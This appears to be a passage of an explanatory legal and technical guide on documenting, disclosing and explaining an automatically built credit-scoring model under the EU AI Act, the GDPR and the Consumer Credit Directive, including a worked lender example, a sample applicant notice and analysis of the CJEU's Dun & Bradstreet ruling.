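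> The model ranks applicants for personal loans by their risk of falling 90 days behind within one year. We searched for the highest AUC because we move the cut-off when our funding costs change, and we need a good ranking at every cut-off. AUC ignores the size of the loan and the level of the predicted risk, so we tested calibration separately. We allowed logistic regression, additive models and boosted trees, but excluded neural networks because nobody on our team could maintain them. We stopped run 1 after 40 candidates because the software was filling blank incomes with the median, and our loan officers could not explain a figure that the applicant never gave. Run 2 had an "income not stated" input and tried 200 candidates. We kept both logs. Run 2 produced an ensemble of 12 models with an AUC of 0.781, while the best additive model scored 0.772. We then used each model to select the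 riskiest 1,200 of 12,000 loans that neither run had used. The ensemble's selection included 384 defaulters and the additive model's included 372. We therefore chose the ensemble, although we need separate software to explain its predictions. If those explanations fail our tests, we will use the additive model. We also compared age groups, using ages taken from the customer files for this test only. The ensemble's selection included 312 of the 2,400 borrowers under 30, and 81 of those 312 defaulted (26%). Among the older borrowers selected, 34% defaulted. The model therefore seems to overestimate the risk of younger people, and the system will not go live until we have found the cause. The head of credit modelling and the head of lending have signed and dated this record.

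An authority could check nearly every sentence of the second entry against a log or a test report. It could also disagree with the lender's choice of the ensemble, because the entry records what the lender gained and gave up.

### Templates and generated documentation

Existing templates for this kind of record include datasheets, which describe a dataset's origin and contents, and model cards, which summarise a model's intended use and performance. In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) reviewed these and two newer formats made for the AI Act, and concluded that none covered both the Act's requirements and the technical work from design to monitoring after release.

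One proposal offers three open-source templates, for data, models and applications, which refer to each other so that nobody has to enter the same facts twice. This division would suit a lender that trains several models on one table of loans. The proposal also recommends treating each version of a document as fixed, so that a reader can see what the provider knew at the time.

The researchers revised the templates after feedback from developers, platform engineers, legal experts and managers at different companies. They then filled them in for a dataset of skin tones, a neural network that outlines people in photographs, and a safety system for construction sites. None of the three involves scoring people from a table of records, so the tests reveal little about how to document a credit model and its hundreds of rejected candidates. User feedback can show that staff are able to complete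 a template, but not whether an authority would accept the result.

A pipeline could automatically fill in some fields of these templates, such as settings and scores. In walkthroughs of existing tools, Narayanan simulated business users without expert knowledge who tried to find bias in hiring data, correct it and create an audit report. Any automatically generated report will omit fairness-related steps that the tool did not record, even if the report looks complete. Narayanan also notes that vendors such as DataRobot and Dataiku are adding audit trails, which would help with this gap.

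A language model can write a convincing explanation of why depth 6 suits the lending market even when no one chose it for that reason. The lender can use software to draft the factual parts of the documentation, but should mark those parts as generated and have staff write the reasons.

### The simplified form and the missing standards

Smaller firms may present the Annex IV elements in a simplified manner. The AI Omnibus extended this option from small and medium-sized enterprises to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies. Firms that choose it must use a form that the Commission has to create, but the Act sets no deadline for creating it. The file must still contain every element of Annex IV, so a small lender must also give a rationale for its design choices. A small lender that belongs to a large bank would usually not qualify for the simplified option, because the definitions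 count the staff of linked companies.

Providers of any size should eventually be able to use harmonised standards to see what a good file looks like. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each finished standard and, if it accurately reflects the Act, has a reference to it published in the Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

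Work on the EU standards for AI is well behind schedule. A timeline from the Council of the EU shows that the deadline moved from April 2025 to August 2026. In October 2025, the standards bodies decided to save time by letting a draft skip the formal vote if the public enquiry had a positive outcome. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measure as exceptional and temporary. The bodies hold comments from the enquiry for the next version and start work on it straight after publication, so firms that adopt an early standard can expect a revision. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the bodies draft these standards.

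One standard, EN 18286, is ready. It covers quality management systems, the internal procedures by which a provider controls its work, according to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert records that the standards bodies adopted it in July 2026. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced on 19 October that the Official Journal had published its reference.

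EN 18286 does little for the lender's model file because it covers quality management, a duty under Article 17, which is in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Point 7 of Annex IV concerns the Section 2 requirements on data, documentation, oversight and accuracy. Where a provider has no harmonised standard to apply, point 7 requires a detailed description of the provider's own solutions. A cybersecurity standard may come next; iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page lists its publication date as January 2027. For the remaining requirements, the lender can cite other standards, such as the international report on bias that AESIA recommends, but these carry no presumption of compliance.

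### What the GDPR adds

The GDPR has no equivalent of Annex IV, but the search record also helps the lender meet its accountability duty, for instance by showing why each input is necessary.

Article 30 of the GDPR requires a record of processing activities, which lists purposes, types of people and data, recipients, planned deletion dates and security measures. It doesn't require the record to explain how the model works. Training on old loans and scoring new applicants serve different purposes, so the lender should give each its own entry. If the pipeline runs in the cloud, the lender should list the cloud company as a recipient.

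To test a model for ethnic bias, a lender may need data on ethnicity, which the GDPR restricts. Article 4a of the AI Act, added by the AI Omnibus, permits providers of high-risk systems to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The lender must state in its record of processing why it needed the data and why other data, such as synthetic data, would not have worked. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, after which nobody can repeat the test, so it should describe the method in detail and keep the totals for each group. The lender does not need Article 4a to test for bias by sex or age, because the GDPR does not class either as sensitive data.

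The most demanding document is the data protection impact assessment under Article 35. The lender needs one because it systematically evaluates people by automated means and bases significant decisions on the results. The assessment must be done before processing starts, but the search itself processes 60,000 people's data, and nobody knows what the model will look like until the search ends. The lender can therefore assess the data, the candidates the search may try and the metric before the search, then add the finished model's errors and its effects on different groups before scoring the first applicant.

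From 2 December 2027, Article 27 of the AI Act will require a fundamental rights impact assessment as well. The two overlap but have different subjects:

| | Data protection impact assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries it out | The controller | Deployers that are public bodies, provide public services, score credit, or price life and health insurance |
| What it examines | The processing of personal data, including training | The use of the system in the deployer's own work |
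| Main contents | Purpose, necessity, proportionality, risks, safeguards | Period and frequency of use, affected groups, likely harms, oversight, response if harm occurs |
| Does an authority receive it? | Only if a high risk remains | Yes, the deployer reports the results |

An ordinary private employer that uses AI to select job applicants would usually need only the first, while a benefits office or a lender would need both.

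The AI Omnibus lets deployers avoid some duplication. Where the data protection assessment already meets an obligation, the deployer can refer to the relevant sections or copy them into the other document. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, must provide a template questionnaire that allows this. The European Office of Cyprus's list of planned guidance includes such a template and joint guidelines from the Commission and the European Data Protection Board on how the two laws fit together.

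The lender can reuse the model description and most of the error and bias analysis from its data protection assessment in its fundamental rights assessment, but it cannot reuse the whole document. The risks to past borrowers, whose records trained the ensemble, belong in the data protection assessment because the ensemble is no longer used to decide anything about their loans. The fundamental rights assessment has to cover what happens after a wrong refusal, including who handles the complaint and when the lender would stop using the system.

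## Informing deployers and affected people before the model is used

The lender writes its technical documentation for authorities, who may never read it, but loan officers and applicants need information before the model is used. An officer has to know what a predicted risk of 0.31 means before relying on it, and an applicant has a right to know, before she sends in the form, that a computer will make the decision.

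Article 13 of the AI Act governs what providers tell deployers. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR and Article 26 of the AI Act govern what organisations tell the people they assess. The GDPR duties already apply. The AI Act duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*.

### Instructions for the people who use the scores

Besides designing a high-risk system whose output deployers can interpret, a provider must supply instructions for use. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must be concise, complete, correct and clear. Besides the provider's contact details, they must contain:

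- the system's intended purpose;
- its tested accuracy, the metric, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change the accuracy;
- known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse;
- when appropriate, performance for particular groups and specifications for the input data;
- where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, and information that helps deployers interpret that output;
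- changes the provider has planned in advance;
- the human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation;
- computing needs, expected lifetime and maintenance and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.

An AUC of 0.781 would satisfy the point about the metric, but an officer with a single file can do little with it. It is more useful for the officer to know that, in the lender's test on fresh loans, about two in three of the borrowers whom the ensemble ranked as riskiest repaid. That is a reason to look properly at a contested refusal. The input specification also matters. If the form does not make clear that "income" means monthly income after tax, someone will enter a yearly figure and get a meaningless prediction.

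Gaps in the instructions cause gaps in the deployer's own work. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must monitor the system based on the instructions and use the information in their data protection impact assessments. If the seller leaves out a risk, a lender that buys the finished system can't assess it.

### What "where applicable" lets a provider omit

The point about explaining output does not apply to a scoring system with no explanation function, because it requires the seller only to describe such a function, not to build one. But the general requirement in Article 13(1) and the point on oversight measures apply whether or not the system has one. The seller can therefore leave out an explanation function only if deployers can interpret the output without it, which is easy for an additive model and much harder for the ensemble.

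Article 13(1) mentions interpreting a prediction but not explaining it, so a provider could argue that a calibrated score and a page of guidance are enough. An officer can interpret a score of 0.31 if she knows that about 31 in 100 such applicants default. She needs to know that this applicant's debts pushed the score above 0.25 to explain it.

The opposing argument relies on the same paragraph, which ties the degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of the chapter, including oversight by competent people. An officer who sees only the number 0.31 cannot tell a sound prediction from one based on a mistyped income. An engineering guide, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, also lists explanation techniques as a way to help meet Article 13(1). This argument seems stronger for a system that scores people, although the Act does not expressly require reasons for every prediction.

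The reference to Section 3 also leaves out the right to an explanation in Article 86 and the GDPR's duties to applicants. A seller could therefore comply with Article 13 even if the lender that bought its system cannot adequately explain a refusal to an applicant. The lender should require an explanation function in the contract.

The wording "when appropriate" gives providers only limited room to omit results for particular groups. A provider might leave these results out because it never measured them. But if a test shows that its model overestimates the risk of borrowers under 30, the provider must disclose this as a known risk to fundamental rights, because the duty to disclose such risks applies without the qualifier "when appropriate".

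The Commission planned to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements during 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus, but none seem to have appeared by early December. Until they do, a provider whose system lacks an explanation function should write "this system does not explain individual predictions". Buyers can act on that statement, but if it is left out, they can't tell whether the system lacks the function or the provider forgot to mention it.

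### What people must learn, and when

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires three pieces of information about automated decisions, whether the data come from the person or from elsewhere: the fact that they take place, meaningful information about their logic, and their significance and likely consequences for the person. The AI Act adds shorter notices about high-risk systems.

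| Provision | Who must receive the information | When |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 13(2)(f) | People who supply their own data | When the controller obtains the data |
| GDPR, Article 14(2)(g) | People whose data come from another source | Within a month at most, and no later than the first message to them or the first disclosure to someone else |
| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Workers' representatives and affected workers | Before an employer puts the system into service or uses it at the workplace |
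| AI Act, Article 26(11) | People about whom an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions | No time stated |

Article 14 of the GDPR allows up to a month to inform people whose data came from another source, but that time is of little use to a lender that decides within minutes. If the lender also buys data from a credit agency, it should use the application form to name the agency and explain how it will decide, before the applicant submits the form. It would not have to repeat the information later, because Article 14 exempts what the person already knows.

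Article 26(11) sets no time, so a lender could argue that a line in the refusal letter is enough. But the applicant could then no longer choose to apply elsewhere, and a sentence on the form costs nothing. Recital 93 adds that the information should include the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. The duty also covers systems that only assist, so it applies even if an officer reassesses every file. (Article 50 of the AI Act, the subject of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, is a separate duty. It would matter if applicants dealt with a chatbot.)

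Article 26(7) is less clear about whom an employer must inform when software ranks job applicants. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, a page from the Austrian regulator, takes the broader view that the duty includes recruitment systems, although one could argue that such software affects no workers because outside applicants are not yet workers. An employer should follow the broader view, especially because existing staff may apply for the same posts. The lender's own officers are not "subject to" the credit model merely because they work with it, but they would be if managers used it to judge how well each officer decides.

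The 60,000 past borrowers supplied their data to get a loan, and the lender now wants to use those data to build a model. If the original notices did not mention this purpose, Article 13(3) of the GDPR requires the lender to inform the borrowers before the search starts. The lender cannot use the cost of 60,000 letters or emails as an excuse, because Article 13, which covers data collected from the borrowers themselves, lacks Article 14's exception for disproportionate effort. The lender does not have to explain the model's logic to them, since the search is not used to make decisions about them.

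All GDPR notices must be concise, easy to find and in clear and plain language. According to the *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017) by the Article 29 Working Party, the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), this means that an average member of the intended audience should understand the text. The wording should be "concrete and definitive", and the notice should be separate from the contract terms. For complex or unexpected processing, the Working Party also wants controllers to state the most important consequences separately. A controller that is unsure whether people understand its notice can test it on a user panel.

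The EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026) announced in March that 25 data protection authorities would check compliance with the GDPR's information duties during the year. The Brandenburg authority chose to focus on recruitment agencies. A joint report is due to follow.

### Whether anyone must be told that software designed the model

No provision of the GDPR or the AI Act expressly requires an organisation to tell deployers or affected people that an automated pipeline built its model. The GDPR's phrase "automated decision-making" refers to how the organisation makes decisions, not how it built the model. The AI Act requires only the technical documentation to cover the method of development, which Article 13 does not list among the contents of the instructions for use.

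*Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on data protection and AI, offers a sensible test for what to disclose: the information should help people understand how the processing affects them and decide whether to use their other rights. Knowing which inputs count can lead a loan applicant to correct a wrong debt figure, whereas knowing that a search chose a tree depth of 6 gives her nothing to correct or contest. She may well want to know that the lender compared her with past borrowers, and one could argue that this makes the way the lender built its model part of the "logic involved". But a statistician's scorecard relies on the same comparison, and the fact that software tried 200 candidate models adds little.

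This has two limits. If an agent invented an unusual input, such as an applicant's debts relative to those of other applicants in the same batch, the lender has to describe that input just as it would if a person had invented it. A lender that advertises a model as "designed by our credit experts" when an automated search produced it would be misleading people, which is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's fairness principle.

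A deployer has better reasons to ask, because a large search can make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose all 200 candidates were equally good, with a true AUC of 0.770, and chance moved each validation score independently with a standard deviation of 0.004. The highest of 200 such scores lies on average about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would score

$$0.770 + 2.75 \times 0.004 = 0.781$$

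without being any better than the rest. The real effect would be smaller, because the software tests all candidates on the same loans and they share much of the same luck. Still, a deployer that sees only the winning score cannot tell how much of it is luck.

Article 13 of the AI Act indirectly addresses the effect of choosing among many candidate models. The provider must state the accuracy that deployers can expect, and the best validation score among 200 candidates tends to overstate it. If the provider instead reports a result on loans that were not used to train or select the model, the number of candidates matters much less. A human team that tried 200 versions would have the same problem, so a rule that required only the label "built by AutoML" would not address it.

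A label saying that an automated search built the model is also useful because it lets the deployer ask whether the provider plans to rerun the search. If the provider has determined the resulting changes to the model in advance, the instructions for use must describe them.

### A notice for the lender's applicants

The lender could put this text directly above the "send" button, with a link to the full privacy notice for information such as contact details, storage periods and the right to complain. The numbers are only for matching each sentence to a duty.

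> (1) A computer system, not a member of staff, decides whether you get this loan. (2) EU law treats it as a high-risk AI system. (3) It uses your income, your debts and your type of employment, as you state them on this form. (4) It compares them with the records of 60,000 past borrowers and estimates your risk of falling 90 days behind on payments within one year. (5) High debts compared with income are the most common reason for a high estimate. (6) If your estimate is 25% or more, the system refuses your application. (7) If you leave your income blank, your estimate may be higher. (8) After a refusal, you can ask us for the reasons, give us your view, challenge the decision and have a loan officer review your application. (9) We also use applications and repayment records to build and test new versions of this system.

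| Sentence | Duty |
|---|---|
| 1 | GDPR, Article 13(2)(f): automated decisions take place |
| 2 | AI Act, Article 26(11), from 2 December 2027 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | GDPR, Article 13(2)(f): the logic involved |
| 6 | GDPR, Article 13(2)(f): logic and consequences |
| 7 | GDPR, Article 13(2)(e): what happens if the person withholds data |
| 8 | GDPR, Article 22(3), and recital 93 of the AI Act: safeguards and the right to an explanation |
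| 9 | GDPR, Article 13(1)(c): a further purpose |

The lender must check sentence 5 against the finished ensemble, because it cannot know the most common reason before the search ends. Including sentence 9 means the lender will not have to write to these applicants later, as it may now have to write to the 60,000. The GDPR does not expressly require the lender to disclose the 25% cut-off. A lender worried about people adjusting their answers could leave out the figure, but applicants would then not learn that the system refuses many people who would probably repay.

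If an officer reassessed every file, the lender would have to rewrite sentences 1 and 6. Article 13(2)(f) might then no longer require the sentences on logic, but the lender should keep them because the officer would still see the estimate.

### Two notices that would fail

Many organisations would be tempted to write something safer:

> We may use automated tools, including AI, to assess your application on the basis of the information you provide and other relevant factors.

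This would remain true if the lender replaced income with postcode or the ensemble with a fixed rule, so an applicant learns nothing about the logic. The word "may" also leaves it unclear whether a computer makes the decision at all. The lender might defend the wording because it will stay accurate after every retraining, but a more informative notice can last too. The draft notice could still be used after a switch from the ensemble to the additive model, as long as the inputs stay the same and the lender rechecks sentences 5 and 7.

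The other failure looks more conscientious. Suppose the lender had also given the pipeline each applicant's postcode and number of children, and the search had dropped both columns. A compliance officer who works from the original data table might write:

> Our system considers your income, debts, type of employment, postcode and number of children.

A refused applicant with three children may believe that her children counted against her, and complain about that instead of checking her debts. island.is' *Obligation to inform in automatic decision-making* (2025) reports that the CJEU has ruled that controllers must provide information about the process and rules they actually applied. The ruling concerned a request for access, but the GDPR uses the same wording about the logic involved for advance notices.

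This mistake is easy to make with an ensemble, because 11 of its models may ignore the postcode while the twelfth uses it. The lender can check by shuffling the postcodes among its 12,000 test cases and running the whole system again. If no prediction changes, the lender can take the postcode off the list. It should then ask why the credit model needs postcodes.

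## What an individual explanation must contain

Every applicant sees the same notice on the lender's form, but an applicant whom the system has refused at a predicted risk of 0.31 wants to know why it refused her. From 2016 until 2025, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR entitled her to that explanation.

The disagreement began with the GDPR's wording. Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision, but the binding list of safeguards in Article 22(3) does not. Articles 13 and 14 (notices) and Article 15 (access to personal data) require "meaningful information about the logic involved", but do not state whether this information must cover the individual case.

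### The dispute over a "right to explanation"

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, announced the right two years before the GDPR applied. They wrote for computer scientists and gave only a short legal argument, based on the duty to provide meaningful information. They were clearer that an explanation should, at a minimum, show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that people can see which inputs matter most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to a member of a minority. They added that ensembles are particularly hard to explain because they combine many predictions into one.

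*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) argues that the GDPR gives people a "right to be informed" about how a system works in general, but no right to the reasons for a specific decision.

Wachter and colleagues argued that Article 22(3) does not mention an explanation and that a recital cannot add one, because under the CJEU's case law a recital can help to interpret a rule but cannot be a rule itself. The drafting history supports them. The European Parliament wanted to put the explanation in the article, the Council proposed the recital, and the final text followed the Council. Their argument about Article 22 is strong but not conclusive, because the list of safeguards begins with "at least", and they acknowledged that courts could add to it.

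They also argued that Articles 13 and 14 cannot require reasons for individual decisions, because the controller must give the notices required by these articles before it makes a decision. This argument is convincing when the notice is on a form that applicants read before submitting it.

Article 15 is harder for Wachter and colleagues to explain, because a person can request access after the decision. They replied that Article 15 uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, so it must mean the same general information. In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), Selbst and Powles showed why this reply fails. Articles 13 and 14 rule out individual reasons only because of when the notices are given, and that timing does not apply to Article 15. Selbst and Powles also thought that negotiators might have left the explanation out of Article 22 because other articles already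 covered it.

Selbst and Powles based the right to explanation on the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". The information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, presumably someone without technical training. As a practical test, they proposed that it must at least enable her to use her rights, such as contesting the decision or judging whether she has a discrimination claim. They did not want the law to prescribe a particular method of explanation, because a fixed rule could exclude useful models that people can explain in some other way.

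Malgieri and Comandé argued in the same year for a right to "legibility". In a later Opinion on this question for the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Advocate General cited their article in connection with the two senses of "meaningful": a person must be able to understand the information, and it must matter to her.

### When general information misleads

Selbst and Powles also doubted that anyone can explain a system in general without explaining its individual decisions. A trained model normally gives the same output for the same inputs. Someone with a complete description of the model and the applicant's data can therefore work out how the model reached her result.

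This is correct for a complete description, but no applicant could use a complete description of 12 combined models. A short description omits details, which for some applicants include the reason they were refused. The lender's additive model, with its starting value of −2.0, illustrates the problem.

| | Income | Debts | Employment | Total with starting value | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
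| First applicant | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| Second applicant | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.31 |

The lender's notice gives high debts as the most common reason for a high estimate. That explains the first refusal but misleads the second applicant, who might spend a year paying off debts that hardly affected the estimate. Selbst and Powles accept that a typical person can learn a good deal from average importance, while an unusual person learns nothing from it. They conclude that the information must be meaningful to each person, because each person holds the right individually.

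### Whether an explanation is the right remedy

Edwards and Veale raised a different objection in their 2017 article "Slave to the Algorithm?". As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it, an accurate account of which inputs mattered is not meaningful if the person cannot use it to contest, correct or object. In a follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they pointed out that Article 22 is mainly a right to stop processing unless a human reviews the decision. The article's subtitle suggests they were more interested in a right to better decisions.

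Their objection has force because some defects cannot be seen in any single case. In the lender's test on fresh loans, the ensemble seemed to overestimate the risk of borrowers under 30. A 26-year-old who is refused a loan and told that her debts raised her estimated risk cannot discover this, because it shows only when many borrowers are compared. But an individual explanation could reveal that someone typed her debts as €41,000 instead of €14,000, which a group comparison would not. The objection is therefore a reason to test models by group in addition to explaining individual decisions.

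### A refused phone contract at €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the main legal question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman identified as CK after an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. The assessment was carried out by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency then called Bisnode.

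CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". In October 2019, the Federal Administrative Court held that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score, and that the agency should at least have given sufficient reasons why it could not explain more.

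That decision became final, but the agency gave CK no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, nevertheless found that the agency had done enough. CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to help determine exactly what information the agency had to give her.

The expert's minimum list contained the personal data used, the mathematical formula, CK's value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the agency would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court had a particular reason to want a check because the information CK received suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the agency's actual assessment had led to her being refused a €10 contract.

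### What the controller has to explain

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in using the person's data to obtain that result.

The judges reached this conclusion in three steps. They first compared language versions of the GDPR. The word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in Dutch and Portuguese and to "significant" in Spanish, and the judges treated these senses as complementary. The words "procedure" and "principles" come from the Czech and Polish versions of "logic". Next, they turned to Article 12, which requires concise, intelligible information in plain language. Finally, they considered the right's main purpose, which is to let people express their view and contest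 the decision. People cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

This is close to the test that Selbst and Powles proposed. The judges also used recital 71, but only to interpret Article 15, so they did not have to decide whether a recital can create a right. They agreed that Articles 13, 14 and 15 belong together, but did not conclude that Article 15 gives a right only to general information. They did not discuss the drafting history.

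The judgment excludes several answers that a lender might prefer to give:

- **A formula.** Sending the applicant a complex mathematical formula or an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible.
- **Every step.** A detailed description of all the steps fails for the same reason. Forty pages on how the 12 models prepare data and combine their outputs would not explain the refusal.
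- **A plea of complexity.** A complicated system does not release the controller from the duty. The lender chose to use an ensemble and has to find a way to explain its result.
- **A description of some other procedure.** Because the explanation must cover what was "actually applied", the agency had to explain why its real assessment differed from the result it gave CK.

The judges also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) had promoted this kind of statement as a way to explain a decision without disclosing the model. The refused loan applicant, for example, might be told that she would have got the loan with debts of €9,000 instead of €14,000.

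The judges wrote only that the national court "could" accept such information. A single statement of this kind can also leave out too much. For example, the applicant may learn that her debts mattered but not that the system used her type of employment. The judgment also requires that people can understand which of their data the controller used. The lender should therefore list the inputs and add the statement about debts.

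### What the judgment left open

The CJEU did not say whether the controller must disclose how much each input counted. The Advocate General, whose advice does not bind the judges, thought the information should describe the method, the criteria and their weighting. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that people must be able to understand which data were used "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, however, and the quoted words are missing from the corresponding paragraph in the English text of the judgment.

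Arguably, nobody understands a procedure without some idea of what counted most. The counterargument is that the judges knew the Advocate General's view and did not adopt it in their answer. A lender can avoid the dispute by listing the main reasons in order of importance, without numbers. This would give an applicant most of what she could use, and a court seems unlikely to require more for an ordinary refusal.

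It is also unclear whether people may verify the explanation. The Vienna court asked this, and the Advocate General wanted people to be able to confirm an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The CJEU replied only that people can check their personal data under the general right of access. An applicant can therefore find out that the lender recorded her income wrongly, but she may have to trust its statement that her debts were the main reason for the decision. This matters more for an ensemble than for an additive model, because the lender's own staff may be relying on software that only approximates what the ensemble computed.

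The right is still limited to automated decisions under Article 22, so the judgment does not help an applicant whose file a loan officer really reassessed.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet relied on trade secrecy from the beginning. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret of the controller or a third party. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a provision, because a member state cannot decide in advance how to weigh interests that differ from case to case.

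A controller that considers information protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the information contains other people's personal data, like the list of scores that the expert in Vienna wanted. A judge could check CK's score against that list without showing her the list.

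EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and is subject to reasonable steps by its holder to keep it secret. The lender could hardly claim this for its three inputs, which it names on the application form. The exact weights of the 12 models might qualify, but a good explanation does not need them. The Advocate General expected few conflicts because people are not entitled to technical details that they could not understand.

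The judgment sets no deadline or procedure for handing such information to the authority or court. On a sensible reading, the lender need not send anything if it can fully explain the refusal without revealing the secret. If it withholds something the applicant needs, it cannot just wait for her to sue.

If a lender bought its scoring system, the trade secrets belong to the software company and the lender may not have them. The contract should therefore let the lender obtain the necessary information and pass it to an authority or court.

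### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations". It differs from the GDPR's right in almost every element. The new Consumer Credit Directive adds another version for loans.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the explanation? | Controller | Deployer | Creditor |
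| Which decisions count? | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Those based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, with such effects, that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights | Creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data |
| What must it cover? | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the result | The system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, its significance and its effects on the decision |
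| Does it give way to other law? | No, but authorities and courts weigh trade secrets and other people's rights | Yes, where EU law already provides the right; other exceptions in law also apply | No comparable rule |

The duty falls on the deployer, so a software company that only sold the scoring system owes the applicant nothing under Article 86. If a credit agency runs the system and a bank refuses the loan, then on a strict reading neither would owe an explanation, because the agency does not decide on the loan and the bank could argue that it only received a number. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU refused to accept such a gap under the GDPR. A court could prevent the same gap under Article 86 by holding that a bank that orders a score is using the system.

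Article 86 covers more decisions than the GDPR's right because it also applies when a person took part in the decision. It excludes systems for critical infrastructure. The harm condition depends partly on what the person "considers", so a refused applicant can ask for reasons without first proving discrimination. She does have to show that the decision had legal or similarly significant effects, which is easy for a refused loan.

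Article 86 of the AI Act also requires different content from the GDPR. The "role of the AI system" includes whether the officer saw the predicted risk before or after reading the file, and whether the officer could depart from it. The "main elements of the decision" can include reasons unrelated to the model, such as an officer's doubts about a payslip. Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 does not mention the system's logic, so a deployer could argue that it need only report that the system predicted a risk of 0.31 and that this was decisive.

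That argument is weak when the predicted risk was the main element of the decision, because an explanation that gives only the score of 0.31 leaves the applicant with nothing to contest. If an officer made the decision for other reasons, a brief account of the model may well be enough. The CJEU has not yet interpreted the article, and it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it before December 2027.

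### How far Article 86 gives way

Article 86(3) of the AI Act limits the right to an explanation to cases where other EU law does not already provide it. The GDPR already covers refusals made without human involvement, so the right is mainly useful when a person took part in the decision.

Article 86 may be of little use for credit scoring. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that it does not apply to credit scoring at all because the Consumer Credit Directive provides the explanation. This is persuasive for most personal loans, but the words "only to the extent" in Article 86 suggest that another law displaces it only where that law provides the same right to an explanation.

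Two gaps would remain on this reading. The directive protects consumers, so a self-employed plumber who borrows to buy a van for her business would have to rely on Article 86, which applies because Annex III covers the scoring of sole traders. The directive also requires an explanation of the creditworthiness assessment, but a lender may refuse a creditworthy applicant for another reason, such as a cap on its lending in one region. If the decision was still based partly on the scoring system's output, Article 86 could require the lender to give that reason.

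### The duty in the Consumer Credit Directive

The directive matters most to the lender because it applies as soon as automated processing is "involved" in the assessment. The processing need not be the sole basis for the decision, and the lender need not "draw strongly" on a score. Even if a loan officer studies every file and sees a predicted risk of 0.31 among the papers, the applicant can still ask for an explanation.

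Member states had to apply the directive's rules from 20 November 2026. A directive binds private companies through national law, so the lender must follow its own country's statute. If that country is late in implementing the directive, an applicant normally cannot enforce it against the lender. The rules do not cover loans secured by a mortgage or, in general, loans above €100,000. Where the rules apply, the lender cannot use the uncertain date of Article 86 as a reason to ignore a request.

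The wording resembles the GDPR's, and Górski treats the GDPR as an important guide to interpreting it. He lists possible meanings of "logic", from the fact that the lender used AI, to the effect of the data in general or in one case, to a full set of formulas. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment makes the first and last hard to defend, since disclosing only that AI was used explains nothing and formulas alone are unintelligible. The directive also requires the lender to explain the "risks" of the processing. For a credit model, the obvious risk is that the estimate may be wrong for this applicant.

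Górski wants lenders to go further and justify their decisions. A judge who relies on an expert has to explain why the expert's opinion supports the judgment, but is not expected to describe the brain activity behind it. A bank should likewise connect the facts of the case to the law and the contract in an argument that the applicant can follow. He doubts that lists of weights help consumers, because people without training in machine learning often do not know how to interpret them.

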